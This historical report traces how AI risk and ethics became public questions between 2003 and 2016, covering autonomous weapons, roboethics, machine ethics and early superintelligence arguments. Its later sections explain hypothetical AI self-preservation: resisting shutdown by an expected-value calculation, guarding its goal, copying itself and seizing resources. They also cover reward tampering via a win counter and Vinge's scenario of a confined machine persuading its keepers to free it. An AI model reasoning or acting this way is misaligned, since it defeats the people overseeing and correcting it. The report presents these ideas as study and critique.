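# How AI risk and ethics became public questions, 2003 to 2016: autonomous weapons, jobs, discrimination and superintelligence

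## The debate before 2003 and the terms it used

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the branch of computing that tries to make machines do what takes intelligence in people, such as playing chess, recognising a face or planning a route. People have worried about AI for about as long as the field has existed, but for decades they were mostly a few mathematicians, computer scientists and novelists, and hardly any government took up the issue. That changed between 2003 and 2016. Campaigners asked the United Nations to ban weapons that choose their own targets. Economists tried to count the jobs that software could take over, reporters tested programs that rate criminal defendants, and a philosopher's book about machines far cleverer than people became a bestseller.

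The starting year is partly a convenience. In 2003 the British astronomer Martin Rees published *Our Final Century*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom published an early paper on the ethics of superintelligent machines, and the United States invaded Iraq, where its army later took armed ground robots. The end year is better justified, because by then organisations with money and staff had taken up the questions. For 2016 alone, Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of AI safety* lists a new research centre and the Partnership on AI, as well as the Obama administration's efforts to understand the subject and the decision by Open Philanthropy, a large American funder, to make AI safety a focus area.

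Historians of AI safety divide this history at different dates. The same timeline shows the field becoming mainstream from 2013, and *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline* (Burden et al., 2023) starts its modern period shortly after Bostrom's 2014 bestseller. Those dates suit a history of superintelligence better than one of autonomous weapons, since academics were arguing about robots that kill years earlier.

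In this report, a specialist audience means people who follow these questions through their work or a long-standing interest. They are roboticists, philosophers, weapons lawyers and members of futurist mailing lists, and they read journals and go to workshops. A general audience means everyone else, reached through newspapers, television and popular books. It includes legislators and diplomats who have to take a position on a technology they have never worked on.

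### What machines could do

IBM's chess computer Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997. Chess suits computers because the rules are complete and a program can search millions of positions a second. But in 2003 no program could reliably tell a cat from a dog in an ordinary photograph. The neural networks that transformed image recognition took off only in 2012, as Burden and colleagues recount.

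A race in the Mojave Desert on 13 March 2004 showed how much this mattered outside the laboratory. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, offered a million dollars to the team whose driverless vehicle completed a 142-mile course fastest, within ten hours. DARPA's *Grand Challenge 2004 Final Report* (2004) records that 106 teams applied and fifteen qualified. The best vehicle got 7.4 miles before it veered off course on a mountain switchback and got stuck on a bank of earth. A rock the size of a football stopped another. One vehicle kept sensing bushes beside the road, backing up and correcting itself, until it could go no further at mile 1.2. Four never got fully clear of the start area, and two teams had withdrawn before the start.

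DARPA still called the event a success, partly because more than 450 television news segments covered it, though that is evidence only of publicity. The driving also improved quickly. Vision Systems Design's *Stanford's Stanley wins DARPA Grand Challenge* reported that five vehicles finished the 131.6-mile course in the rerun of October 2005, and that the winner averaged 19.1 miles an hour. Within nineteen months, the first race was no longer a good guide to what driverless vehicles could do.

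### Weapons and the human in the loop

Armed forces had more robots in the air than on the ground. Congress had set a goal of making a third of the army's ground combat vehicles unmanned by 2015, but DARPA acknowledged that unmanned ground vehicles lagged behind aircraft, because terrain, obstacles and weather make driving much harder. The best-known unmanned aircraft was the Predator, which had carried missiles since 2001. A crew on the ground flew it over a satellite link, and people decided each time whether to fire.

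For over twenty years, navies had owned weapons that were far more automatic. The American Phalanx is a radar-guided gun that protects ships. Incoming missiles arrive too fast for a sailor to aim at them, so the gun can find, track and shoot at them by itself once the crew has switched it to automatic.

An autonomous weapon is one that, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. Campaigners call it a "killer robot", while diplomats use the term "lethal autonomous weapons system". Taken literally, the definition includes the Phalanx in automatic mode and excludes the Predator, which is roughly the opposite of what most people picture. A post on the politics blog Duck of Minerva noted that, until late 2012, people had tended to conflate concerns about autonomous weapons with concerns about drones. The definition has held up reasonably well. Human Rights Watch's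 *A Hazard to Human Rights* (2025) still defines these weapons by whether sensor processing, rather than human input, selects the target.

The usual way to sort these weapons is by where the person stands in relation to the "loop" of finding a target and firing at it. Human Rights Watch's *Losing Humanity* (2012) set out three positions, and an imaginary sentry gun on a border fence can illustrate all of them:

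- **In the loop:** the gun picks out a figure and waits, and a soldier must give the command before it fires.
- **On the loop:** the gun fires by itself while a soldier watches the screen and can override it.
- **Out of the loop:** the gun finds the figure and fires, and no person has any part in the decision.

*Losing Humanity*, a November 2012 article on that work from the robotics site Robohub, maintained that a human operator authorised every strike by a military robot. That is fair for drones and ground robots, but not for guns like the Phalanx, if they count as robots.

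The middle position is the hardest to pin down, because a soldier can be on the loop in name only, with half a second to overrule a machine and no information except what the machine supplies. From 2013 on, critics therefore asked for meaningful human control, in which people keep real judgement over each use of force. The argument still continues. In *The End of the Loop*, DiNapoli (2026) grants that the loop is appealing as a simple picture of how people relate to automated processes, but wants the US Department of Defense to adopt meaningful human control of AI.

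The relevant law is international humanitarian law, also called the laws of war. Two of its duties come up constantly in the debate. Distinction means telling civilians from fighters, and proportionality means not attacking where the harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the military gain. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) is the guardian of these laws. It is unrelated to ICRAC, the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, which academics founded in 2009. Governments negotiate limits on particular weapons through the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), under which they banned blinding lasers in 1995. Its member states have discussed autonomous weapons since 2013. They decide by consensus, so one objecting state can block a new rule.

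Political scientists who study how such rules come about use two further terms. A norm entrepreneur is a person who promotes a new rule of conduct before any institution supports it. Henry Dunant, the Swiss businessman whose campaigning after the battle of Solferino led to the Red Cross, is a standard example. A gatekeeper organisation is a well-connected advocacy body whose decision to adopt an issue leads others to adopt it too. Norm entrepreneurs can campaign for years without success until a gatekeeper takes up their cause.

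### Warnings the period inherited

Norbert Wiener, the American mathematician who founded cybernetics (the study of control and communication in animals and machines), gave a warning that AI researchers were still quoting in 2016. *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (Wiener, 1960) starts from checkers programs that learned to beat their own programmers after ten to twenty hours of play. He argued that people might understand such a machine only long after it had finished its task, too late to stop it. He concluded that anyone who starts a fast machine they cannot interrupt must make sure beforehand that its goal is "the purpose which we really desire" and not just something that looks like it.

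His worst case was a military machine that learned from war games, since nobody can train one on a series of real nuclear wars. If the game's scoring differs from what the country wants, the machine may find a policy that wins on points but destroys the country.

Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT, objected to some uses of computers even if the machines worked correctly. In 1966 he had released ELIZA, a program that imitated a psychotherapist largely by turning the user's remarks into questions. His own secretary, who had watched him build it, asked him to leave the room so that she could talk to it in private. The New Republic's *The Inventor of the Chatbot Tried to Warn Us About A.I.* recounts the episode and the conclusion he drew in his book *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976) that, since nobody knows how to make computers wise, "we ought not now to give computers tasks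 that demand wisdom". *Judging Computation* quotes a passage in which he accepted that computers can make judicial decisions and psychiatric judgements, but held that people ought not to give them such tasks. Better programs would therefore not answer his objection, which returned in substance when courts began to use software to score defendants.

The British mathematician I. J. Good was much more hopeful. His *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965) opened with the claim that human survival depends on building such a machine early. He defined it as a machine that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, he argued, it could design better machines, causing an "intelligence explosion" that would leave human intelligence far behind. The first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention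 people needed to make, provided it was "docile enough" to tell them how to control it.

Good valued an ultraintelligent machine at a "megakeynes", a million times what the economist John Maynard Keynes had been worth to the world, but said he was uncertain whether the value would be positive or negative. His argument assumes, without really defending it, that each improvement doesn't make the next one much harder. Ultraintelligence is now usually called superintelligence, Bostrom's word for an intellect far better than the best human minds in practically every field.

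Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, presented a darker view at a symposium that NASA sponsored in 1993. He used the term "Singularity" for a supposed point at which technical progress becomes too fast for people to follow. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) said he would be surprised if greater-than-human intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030, and he named human extinction as one possible result.

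Vinge doubted that the proposed safeguards would work. Confining the machine would fail, he argued, because a mind running a million times faster than its keepers would eventually talk them into some seemingly helpful step that freed it. Building strict rules into it would make it less able than its unrestricted rivals, which competition would then favour. A legal ban would only ensure that somebody else built one first. He accepted, however, that the Singularity might never come if computer hardware stopped improving or if the brain turned out to be vastly more powerful than most estimates suggested.

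These warnings were mostly addressed to specialists. Bill Joy's reached a much wider audience, partly because he was the co-founder and chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems. In *Why the future doesn't need us*, a long essay for the magazine *Wired*, Joy (2000) traced his alarm to a conversation in a hotel bar with the inventor Ray Kurzweil, who expected people to merge with robots. Joy thought that intelligent robots might be possible by 2030, but his central point was about self-replication more than intelligence. Robots, engineered organisms and microscopic machines could reproduce themselves, whereas a bomb explodes only once, and individuals or small groups might be able to make them with knowledge alone. He compared the scientists of his own day with the physicists who kept building the atomic bomb after Germany's defeat had removed their original reason.

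By July, Karin (2000), a supercomputing director, was noting a CNN interview and appearances at Aspen Institute forums in a reply to the essay. So there was a general audience for the subject before 2003. But it is hard to identify an organisation or a policy on AI that resulted from the attention, and robots were only one of the three technologies in the essay.

Much the same is true of Rees's *Our Final Century*, which gave present civilisation no better than even odds of lasting to 2100. That figure covered engineered diseases, runaway nanomachines and superintelligent computers as well as nuclear war, so it doesn't show how much Rees feared AI in particular. In *How soon will robots take over the world?*, Rees recalled that his publisher removed the question mark he had wanted at the end of the title, and that the American edition became *Our Final Hour*.

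For the stranger hazards, Rees multiplied a tiny probability by an enormous loss, so a one-in-a-million chance of killing six billion people counts as much as the certain deaths of six thousand. The physicist Robert Park, reviewing the book for *Issues in Science and Technology* under the title *End of the world?* (2003), replied that for self-copying nanomachines the probability was zero, because bacteria already copy themselves and they stop when the local food runs out. He added that excessive caution can also harm people, since the science it might hold back could deflect an asteroid or identify a new virus.

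Later writers call dangers of this kind existential risks, meaning that they could cause human extinction or permanently ruin humanity's prospects. In 2003 Rees, a very senior scientist, listed superintelligent computers among the century's hazards, but he found the people most occupied with them faintly ridiculous. Burden and colleagues note that he placed Vinge and Kurzweil at or beyond "the visionary fringe" and likened belief in the singularity to belief in the Rapture, when, in some Christian teaching, the faithful rise to heaven.

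### Asimov, the Terminator and two kinds of ethics

Most people first met these ideas in fiction. Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R.* (1920) introduced the word "robot" to English and ended in a robot revolt that wiped out humanity. The Three Laws of Robotics in Isaac Asimov's short story "Runaround" (1942) forbid a robot to harm a person or let one come to harm, then require it to obey orders, then to protect itself, with each law giving way to the ones before it. In the story, the laws leave a robot running in circles, stuck between a casually given order and a danger to itself, though readers often remember them as a solution.

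The *Terminator* films, the third of which opened in 2003, presented a more violent picture, in which an artificial intelligence called Skynet sets out to exterminate humanity and armed humanoid machines do the killing. The films combined weapons that pick their own targets with an artificial intellect that escapes control, two subjects that specialists would mostly discuss separately. Reporters who mentioned the films in later years tended to combine the two subjects as well.

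Asimov influenced researchers more directly. The journalist Mitchell Waldrop introduced the term "machine ethics" in 1987 and explicitly called for such an ethics in the spirit of the Three Laws. Machine ethics is the attempt to build moral rules or moral reasoning into machines, whereas roboethics is the ethics of the people who design, sell and use robots. For a robot that reminds patients to take their pills, machine ethics covers what the robot should do when a patient refuses, and roboethics covers whether a hospital should replace a nurse with it.

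A related division later appeared across AI research. AI safety researchers, whose predecessors include Good and Vinge, have focused mainly on loss of control and accidents. Researchers in AI ethics have focused mainly on fairness, accountability and power, which are much closer to Weizenbaum's concerns.

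## Robot ethics begins with the Sanremo symposium of 2004

Gianmarco Veruggio coined the word "roboethics" in 2002 and introduced it at a symposium in Sanremo on 30 and 31 January 2004. He was a roboticist at Italy's National Research Council in Genoa and also ran an association called the Scuola di Robotica (School of Robotics). Veruggio (2005) argued in *The Birth of Roboethics* that nuclear physicists and genetic engineers had confronted the ethics of their work only under pressure from "dramatic and troubling events", and he wanted roboticists to begin before anything had gone wrong.

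They met at Villa Nobel, the last home of Alfred Nobel, the inventor of dynamite. Veruggio's partners were Paolo Dario, who directed a robotics laboratory in Pisa, and José Maria Galvan, a Catholic theologian in Rome. The organisers' closing report, Scuola di Robotica's *Primo Simposio Internazionale di Roboetica* (2004), lists speakers including Hirochika Inoue, a pioneer of Japan's humanoid robots, and Ronald Arkin of the Georgia Institute of Technology. Philosophers, lawyers and anthropologists also attended. In an interview with Ubois, Arkin recalled guests from the Vatican and from Pugwash, a movement of scientists against nuclear weapons.

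The session titles listed in IRI's *Roboethics*, a history of the field from a robotics institute in Barcelona, range from humanoids to "Robots for the Planet" and don't mention war. But the organisers were clearly thinking about weapons. *La nascita della Roboetica*, the Italian version of Veruggio's 2005 paper, is blunter than the English one. In it, Veruggio warned that rich countries could unleash armies of robots on less advanced peoples, with enormous loss of life on one side only. He also asked whether the designer, the user or the robot itself would be responsible for what a robot did, but he left the question open. A subgroup of American AI researchers was still working on legal and ethical questions in 2009.

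Arkin, whose research the Pentagon had long funded, described the invitation to Sanremo as one part of a "perfect storm". Another part was a video of an American helicopter crew killing suspected insurgents, one of them in a way that he thought came close to violating the Geneva Convention. No robot was involved, but he thought one could have been. He went on to design software meant to keep an armed robot within the laws of war.

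The anthropologist Daniela Cerqui sorted the engineers at Sanremo by their attitude to ethics. Some regarded their work as purely technical and felt no social or moral responsibility for it. Others asked whether robots would be good or bad by their own society's conventions, for instance whether robots would treat people with respect and help the elderly. A few others thought about global inequality and wondered whether rich countries should develop robotics differently so that poor ones got more use out of it. Veruggio reported this without numbers, so we can't tell how common indifference was. Engineers who travel to an ethics symposium are also probably less indifferent than their colleagues.

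Cerqui called the concern with inequality "long-term", a term others later applied to superintelligence. Superintelligence had little place at Sanremo. The blog post *Roboethics (What, Virginia, No Singularity?)* (May 2004) noted that the word "Singularity" was conspicuously absent from the abstracts.

Two proposals at the closing round table had results. Kazuo Tanie proposed a committee on robot ethics. He was president of the Robotics and Automation Society of the IEEE, the international professional body for electrical and electronics engineers, and the society set up the committee that year with Tanie, Dario and Arkin as members. Its stated concerns included "the unintended warfare uses of robotics research results". Taken literally, that phrase leaves out robots that researchers build for armies on purpose. Henrik Christensen, coordinator of the European Robotics Research Network (EURON),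 proposed a workshop.

### The Roboethics Roadmap

EURON paid for the workshop, which met in Genoa from 27 February to 3 March 2006. More than fifty scientists and scholars contributed to the resulting Roboethics Roadmap, which EURON (2006) issued in July. The organisers had picked participants partly for their interest in applied ethics, so engineers who saw their work as purely technical had little or no say in it.

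The contributors looked only ten years ahead and reasoned from robots that existed or seemed close. They sorted them into eight kinds, largely following an earlier EURON plan for robotics research, and listed benefits, problems and recommendations for each. They adopted the precautionary principle, under which a threat of harm can justify protective measures before scientists have fully established the cause, but added that precaution should not paralyse research. They said they had no authority to declare principles, and presented the document as a first release for others to correct.

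| Kind of robot | Main problems listed | Main recommendations |
|---|---|---|
| Humanoids | Unpredictable behaviour, hijacking by criminals, lost jobs, emotional attachment, confusion between real and artificial | Limits on autonomy, a recorder like an aircraft's black box, serial numbers, encryption |
| Factory robots | Lost jobs, technical reliability | Welfare policies and retraining |
| Home robots and "intelligent" houses | Loss of privacy, addiction, unclear liability, psychological harm | New safety standards, privacy law, checks on the mental health of lonely users |
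| Networked robots | Hacking, basic services that depend on complex systems, unpredictable teams of robots | Stricter standards for tolerating faults |
| Outdoor robots on land, at sea, in the air and in space | Overexploitation of the planet, threats to other species, conversion to military or terrorist use | Research on environmental effects |
| Medical robots | Cost, fatal breakdowns in surgery, reduced feel for the surgeon | Joint committees with bioethicists, high reliability |
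| Military robots | Failure to cope with the confusion of battle, unpredictability, unclear liability, strain on soldiers in mixed teams | Public debate, critical thinking among researchers, working groups on international rules |
| Educational and entertainment robots | Children losing touch with reality, addiction, attachment to sexual robots | Monitoring by psychologists and consumer groups |

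The lists include only two problems for factory robots, which were already at work in large numbers, while the longest list is for humanoids, which had barely left the laboratory. The lists don't rank the problems or estimate how likely they are, so a fatal breakdown during surgery appears next to the price of the machine. The advice on humanoids is the most practical, because an engineer could act on it. *Robot Ethics*, a 2007 editorial in the journal *Science* by the science-fiction writer Robert J. Sawyer, mentions EURON's plan for guidelines under the same five headings: safety, security, privacy, traceability and identifiability.

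The Roadmap is cautious about weapons. Its list of benefits even includes unemotional behaviour that might be "more ethical than humans", an idea Arkin later defended at length. Veruggio took a firmer line in *Ethical and societal guidelines for Robotics*, a joint interview published in 2010 with Fiorella Operto, who had organised the Sanremo symposium with him. They discussed giving robots a "license to kill", and he held that no country should make so grave a decision alone. He was still asking for an international debate rather than a ban.

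The contributors left out robot consciousness, free will, emotions and rights because they thought these topics premature, which was sensible given their ten-year horizon. They also set aside the moral choices that robots might make. That is harder to defend, since they expected robots that learn to act in ways their designers could not predict. Programs without bodies fell outside the eight kinds too, so the Roadmap contained no specific guidance on programs that score loan applicants or criminal defendants, although non-discrimination was among its general principles.

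The Roadmap also claimed that robotics, unlike other sciences, had not yet had to deal with "dramatic situations", although an industrial robot had killed Robert Williams, a worker at a Ford plant in Michigan, in 1979.

Arkin, himself part of the project, complained in *On the Ethical Quandaries of a Practicing Roboticist* that earlier roboethics meetings had stayed general and, "oddly enough", had not applied theories of ethics to the problems. The criticism fits the Roadmap, which summarises utilitarianism, contract theory and duty-based ethics but doesn't use them to weigh one problem against another. Arkin used his own work as a test case. He had advised Sony for nearly ten years on entertainment robots, including the robot dog Aibo, and the aim was to make owners stop noticing that the robot wasn't alive. The philosopher Robert Sparrow had argued that such robots intrude on old people's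 right to stay in contact with the real world. Arkin told Ubois that one of his daughters worried more about the robot dog than about his work for the Pentagon.

### Roboethics and machine ethics

Other researchers were working on machine ethics, which the Roadmap had set aside. In November 2005 the American Association for Artificial Intelligence held a symposium on the subject near Washington. Its organisers included the computer scientist Michael Anderson and the philosopher Susan Leigh Anderson, who were already writing programs that applied moral principles to cases.

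The best-known book on the subject is *Moral Machines*, by the Yale ethicist Wendell Wallach and the philosopher Colin Allen, published in 2008 but dated 2009. They argued that engineers were already letting machines make decisions with moral consequences, and that no designer could foresee every situation, so the machines would need some ability to take moral considerations into account. An engineer could work from the top down, by programming in a theory or a set of rules, or from the bottom up, by letting the machine learn from examples. Wallach and Allen saw serious problems with both approaches. Rules can conflict, as they did when Asimov's robot ran in circles, and a machine that learns may learn the wrong thing. They expected engineers would have to combine the two.

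They did not need to show that a machine could be a moral person. A machine that adjusts its behaviour when someone is about to get hurt is safer than one that doesn't, even if it has no more moral sense than a thermostat.

Veruggio rejected the idea of an "ethical chip". In his 2007 magazine column *Model behaviour*, he argued that ethics requires a person with free will, which robots lack. Wallach and Allen could accept this and still want machines to make better choices, so the two sides were partly addressing different questions. Their real disagreement was about where to put the effort.

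An eighty-year-old woman who lives with a pill-dispensing robot might refuse her heart medicine one evening. The robot could accept her answer, ask again in an hour or call a nurse. The Andersons wrote a program for a very similar choice, faced by a health worker whose patient rejects a treatment. The program used three duties from medical ethics: to respect the patient's autonomy, to avoid harm and to do good. It worked out a rule from four cases on which ethicists agreed. The health worker should challenge the refusal if the patient is not deciding fully autonomously and if accepting it would either cause some harm or give up a great benefit.

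By that rule, if the woman is confused and a missed dose would harm her, the robot should press her to take it or fetch help. If she understands the risk and can't stand the side effects, it should leave her alone. The rule is easy enough to program, but telling confusion from a considered choice is hard, and the program relied on people to make that judgement.

Roboethics would start with different questions. Did she agree that the robot could report her refusals, and to whom? Has the robot replaced visits from a nurse she liked? If she has a stroke in the morning, who is to blame: the manufacturer, the care company, or the nurse who ignored the alert? Veruggio and Operto wanted designers of personal robots to make the robots' decisions traceable, and they worried about old people losing human company. A record of the evening would help a court assign blame, but the robot could not have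 used it to decide what to do when she shook her head.

### The first official texts

In the spring of 2007 South Korea's Ministry of Commerce, Industry and Energy announced a Robot Ethics Charter that would set standards for manufacturers and users. A science-fiction writer helped draft it. Veruggio welcomed the plan but expected it to take years, because a charter needs answers and roboethics was, he wrote, still "identifying the real questions". A South Korean law of 2008 on promoting intelligent robots provided for such a charter, but about ten years after the announcement IRI could find no reference to the charter and linked only to a mock-up based on a magazine article.

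Britain produced a finished text. In September 2010 two of its research councils, one for engineering and the physical sciences and the other for the arts and humanities, brought together roboticists, lawyers, social scientists and artists, who wrote five Principles of Robotics for the people who design, build and use robots. In outline:

1. Nobody should design robots solely or mainly to kill or harm people, except in the interests of national security.
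2. People, not robots, are the responsible agents, and they should design and operate robots to comply with the law, including the law on privacy.
3. Robots are products, and their makers should ensure that they are safe and secure.
4. Nobody should design a robot to deceive vulnerable users, who should be able to see that it is a machine.
5. It should always be possible to find out who is legally responsible for a robot.

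Unlike Asimov's laws, which give orders to the robot, all five of these rules bind people. This was deliberate, and it rules out the excuse that the machine did it. Under the fourth rule, a manufacturer should not build a pill robot that sighs and pretends to be hurt when the woman refuses her pills. The first rule is much weaker than it looks, because it makes an exception for national security, and most robots built to kill are built for that purpose.

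The principles never had legal force, and their influence was mostly indirect. Alan Winfield, a roboticist who helped write them, also worked on a voluntary British standard on the ethical design of robots, published in 2016.

### How far the subject travelled

The symposium was news in Italy. Veruggio and Galvan announced it at a press conference in the Senate, the president of the republic sent a telegram, and the news programmes of all three channels of RAI, the public broadcaster, sent crews. The organisers, who were not neutral judges, rated the coverage excellent. Five years later, a documentary on the birth of roboethics was still on the programme of a public robot event covered by Corriere del Mezzogiorno (2009). Abroad, the novelist Bruce Sterling wrote about Sanremo for *Wired*, and Fondazione Bassetti reprinted his remark that Nobel was a benefactor "who enriched the world with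 his weaponry".

The work that followed mostly stayed among specialists. The Roadmap carried the words "restricted circulation" on every page. Its contents spread through *The EURON Roboethics Roadmap*, Veruggio's paper for a conference on humanoid robots, and *Roboethics*, an article by Veruggio and Operto (2006) in an information ethics journal. Sawyer wrote in *Science* that the United States had "yet to jump on the roboethics bandwagon", and suspected that this was because so many American robots were made for the military.

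Part of the explanation is that Veruggio had set out to act before a disaster, so there were no victims for reporters to write about. He had also excluded, for good reasons, the conscious and rebellious robots that interested reporters most. But the lack of a clear demand probably mattered more. The Roadmap recommended standards committees, monitoring and further discussion, which gave legislators nothing specific to vote on. South Korea's charter was only a plan, yet it made headlines around the world because a government was promising rules for robots and journalists already knew of Asimov.

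Roboethics also had no campaign behind it. Most of its promoters were roboticists who ran laboratories, and they had little reason to alarm the public about their own machines. Veruggio had defined the field's purpose as encouraging the development of robotics as well as preventing its misuse.

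## Early arguments about superintelligent machines, 2003 to 2009

The roboticists at Sanremo said almost nothing about superintelligence. A small American charity worked on little else, having first tried to build a superintelligent machine and later warned about the dangers of one. From 2005, a research institute at Oxford also spent part of its time on the subject. With very few staff, the two organizations did most of the early work of presenting AI as an existential risk.

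### The Singularity Institute

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a twenty-year-old American with no university degree, founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence in July 2000 with Brian and Sabine Atkins. On its tax forms, the institute gave its purpose as "Create a Friendly, self-improving Artificial Intelligence", according to Timelines' *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*. *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (Yudkowsky, 2001) set out a design for a benevolent mind. The institute also started work in 2001 on a programming language for building such an AI, but cancelled the project in 2003.

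He had been even more hopeful as a teenager. He later recalled thinking, at sixteen, that he only needed to build a powerful self-improving machine and "wave it cheerily on its way". He did not admit until he was twenty that such a machine might not be good.

The institute moved slowly from building AI to warning about it. In 2003 Yudkowsky was still looking for "extremely bright programmers". In 2007 the institute added fostering a safety research community to its stated purpose, but in 2008 it also helped pay for OpenCog, a project to build general AI. Its tax forms did not mention improving humanity's chances of surviving future technology until 2010. *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, by Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues, gave the aim simply as reducing the risk of a catastrophe from an intelligence explosion. Even so, in Open Philanthropy's *conversation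 about MIRI strategy* (2013), Yudkowsky said that civilisation wasn't handling the friendliness of AI, so the mission was "just go do it". The institute had probably changed its order of work, putting safety theory first, more than its ambition.

The institute was short of money. It moved from Atlanta to the San Francisco Bay Area in February 2005, and that winter Peter Thiel, a co-founder of PayPal, matched $100,000 of donations. He then joined its board of advisors and remained an important donor until 2015. In 2009, according to Timelines, two former employees stole $118,803 from the institute.

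### The institute at Oxford

Nick Bostrom founded the Future of Humanity Institute in 2005 with money from James Martin, a wealthy writer on computing. The university initially approved it for three years. Sandberg (2024), one of the institute's longest-serving researchers, recalls in *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024* that it had three salaried researchers besides the director and did a good deal of work to satisfy funders. Much of that early work was on the ethics of human enhancement, such as drugs that improve memory.

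AI was among the risks that most worried the Oxford institute's staff, but it became a main research topic only after 2009. Bostrom was then writing a book on existential risks in general, and the chapter on AI outgrew the rest and became his 2014 bestseller, *Superintelligence*. In these years, the institute's Oxford affiliation mattered more than the amount of AI research it produced. A philosopher at Oxford could publish on human extinction with a university press and hold a conference on it, as Bostrom did in 2008, with Yudkowsky among the speakers.

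Even after that book came out, GiveWell's *Potential risks from advanced artificial intelligence* (2015) put each organisation's budget at only about $1 million a year.

### Paperclips and chess robots

In a short conference paper, *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Bostrom (2003) warned against assuming that a very intelligent machine would have human motives. His example, now the field's most famous, was a machine whose only goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. A well-meaning team could build such a machine by making a mistake in designing its goals, and it could then turn the Earth, and later parts of space, into paperclip factories.

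Bostrom argued that the machine would also keep its goal. A man who cares about his friends will not choose to become someone who wants to hurt them, because he judges the change by what he cares about now. A paperclip machine would likewise reject a change that led to fewer paperclips. The argument is reassuring only if the first goal is a good one. Bostrom thought the step from human-level AI to superintelligence might take days, so the programmers might have no time to correct a mistake.

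The machine in the 2003 paper resists a change of goal, but the paper doesn't discuss whether it would resist being switched off. Steve Omohundro, an American computer scientist, addressed that question in a ten-minute talk in Memphis in March 2008. Ronald Arkin had just spoken there about the ethics of military robots, and had suggested that some listeners might wish he were discussing chess machines. Omohundro (2009) replied in *AGI-08 Talk*, the published transcript, that even a chess robot could be harmful. Unless its designers were very careful, he said, it would behave like "a human sociopath obsessed with playing chess", resisting attempts to unplug it, copying itself onto other machines and stealing resources.

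Omohundro argued that some things help with almost any goal, so a sufficiently powerful system would try to improve itself, make its goals explicit and consistent, protect those goals from change, protect itself, and acquire space, time, energy and matter. He called these tendencies "basic AI drives".

The drive towards consistency rests on a theorem from economics. Suppose a traveller prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago, and Chicago to Memphis. He will drive in circles, spending time and fuel without ending up better off by his own standards, and a rival could take money from him at each stage. According to the theorem, an agent that avoids every such loss must act as if it were maximising expected utility. That means giving each possible outcome a value, multiplying it by the outcome's probability, and choosing the action with the highest total. Omohundro expected that a machine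 able to inspect its own design would find and remove its inconsistencies.

With Omohundro's drives added, the paperclip story runs as follows. Each step needs an assumption of its own.

| Step | Assumption behind it |
|---|---|
| Engineers tell a machine that runs a factory to make as many paperclips as possible. | The goal has no upper limit and leaves out everything else people value. |
| The machine ranks its possible actions by how many paperclips each would probably yield. | It is an agent that makes plans about the whole world, rather than a tool for one narrow task. |
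| It rewrites its own software and becomes far more capable than the engineers. | It can understand its own design, and each improvement doesn't make the next one much harder. |
| It takes control of more metal, energy and machinery. | More resources always mean more paperclips, and harm to people doesn't count as a cost. |
| It prevents the engineers from changing its goal. | It judges any new goal by the old one. |
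| It prevents them from switching it off. | It can foresee a shutdown, and expects more paperclips if it resists. |
| It wins. | Superior intelligence is enough to overcome people who start with all the power. |

The machine would have a reason to resist being shut down even if it neither feared death nor hated its engineers. Suppose the engineers plan to turn it off tonight. If it lets them, it will make no more paperclips. If it resists, it has, say, a one in ten chance of staying on and making another 100 million. Resisting therefore produces 10 million more paperclips on average than complying.

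The obvious fixes are difficult to get right. An engineer could ask for exactly a million paperclips, followed by a shutdown. Burden and colleagues explain Bostrom's concern that the machine can never be quite certain it has counted correctly, so it might turn the planet into equipment for recounting. An engineer could also make shutdown itself valuable to the machine. If the value is too low, the machine still resists shutdown, and if it is too high, the machine has a reason to make people shut it down. If the value leaves the machine exactly indifferent between shutting down and continuing, it has a reason to take large risks, since it can fall back on a shutdown if they go badly.

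Most of these difficulties depend on the assumption that the machine is a maximiser. Burden and colleagues note that human beings are the most generally intelligent creatures known and don't obviously maximise anything. GiveWell pointed out that narrower tools might change the situation before anyone built an agent of this kind. A badly designed machine might also meet its goal without doing what its designers intended. Omohundro himself described a chess robot whose goal was to raise the number in its own register of games won, so it could stop playing chess and simply raise the number. His remedy was to define the goal in terms of what people want to happen in the world, but nobody knew how to do that.

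Responsible Intelligent Systems' *The fantasies around basic AI drives* (2018) objected that a chess program's goal has no meaning outside the chess moves it searches, so the program could never plan to avoid being unplugged. This is true of Deep Blue, but Omohundro was describing a robot that chooses among actions in the world, and such a robot can predict a shutdown as it would any other event. The objection narrows the range of machines that Omohundro's argument covers but doesn't refute the argument.

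Audiences took the idea badly. Omohundro (2016) recalled in *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence* that people stood up red in the face at some early lectures, although his nine-year-old nephew had no trouble with the idea.

### What the machine should want

If the first goal matters so much, somebody has to choose it. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky (2004) tried to avoid choosing it himself. He wanted a superintelligent machine to work out what all of humanity would ask for if it knew better. His example is a man called Fred, who wants a diamond that is in one of two boxes. Fred asks for box A, but the diamond is in box B. Someone who knows this and hands him box A doesn't help him, because Fred would have asked for box B if he had known where the diamond was.

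He defined humanity's coherent extrapolated volition as what people would wish if they "knew more, thought faster", were closer to the people they wished to be and had grown up longer together. The machine would predict these wishes and act where they agreed. A strong, clear preference of 10 per cent of people might outweigh a weak, muddled preference of 60 per cent. The machine would need much less agreement to prevent something than to bring it about. If the wishes were too chaotic to predict, it should call a programmer or shut down safely.

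Yudkowsky chose this roundabout method mainly because morality changes. Programmers in an age of slavery who wrote their own principles into a machine might have made slavery permanent, and he saw no reason to think that the programmers of 2004 were free of such blind spots. He meant the proposal only as a starting point, which humanity's extrapolated wishes could replace.

Yudkowsky's proposal was a long way from anything an engineer could build. The machine might need a complete reading of everyone's brain, and Burden and colleagues note that Yudkowsky left open how much agreement would count as coherence. Hibbard complained in *Critique of the SIAI Collective Volition Theory* (2005) that Yudkowsky discounted the politics of the period before such a machine existed. That is a serious gap, because a government or company that owned the machine might prefer not to consult the rest of humanity.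 Yudkowsky himself was unsure of the details and noted in the essay that it had gone out of date in two days.

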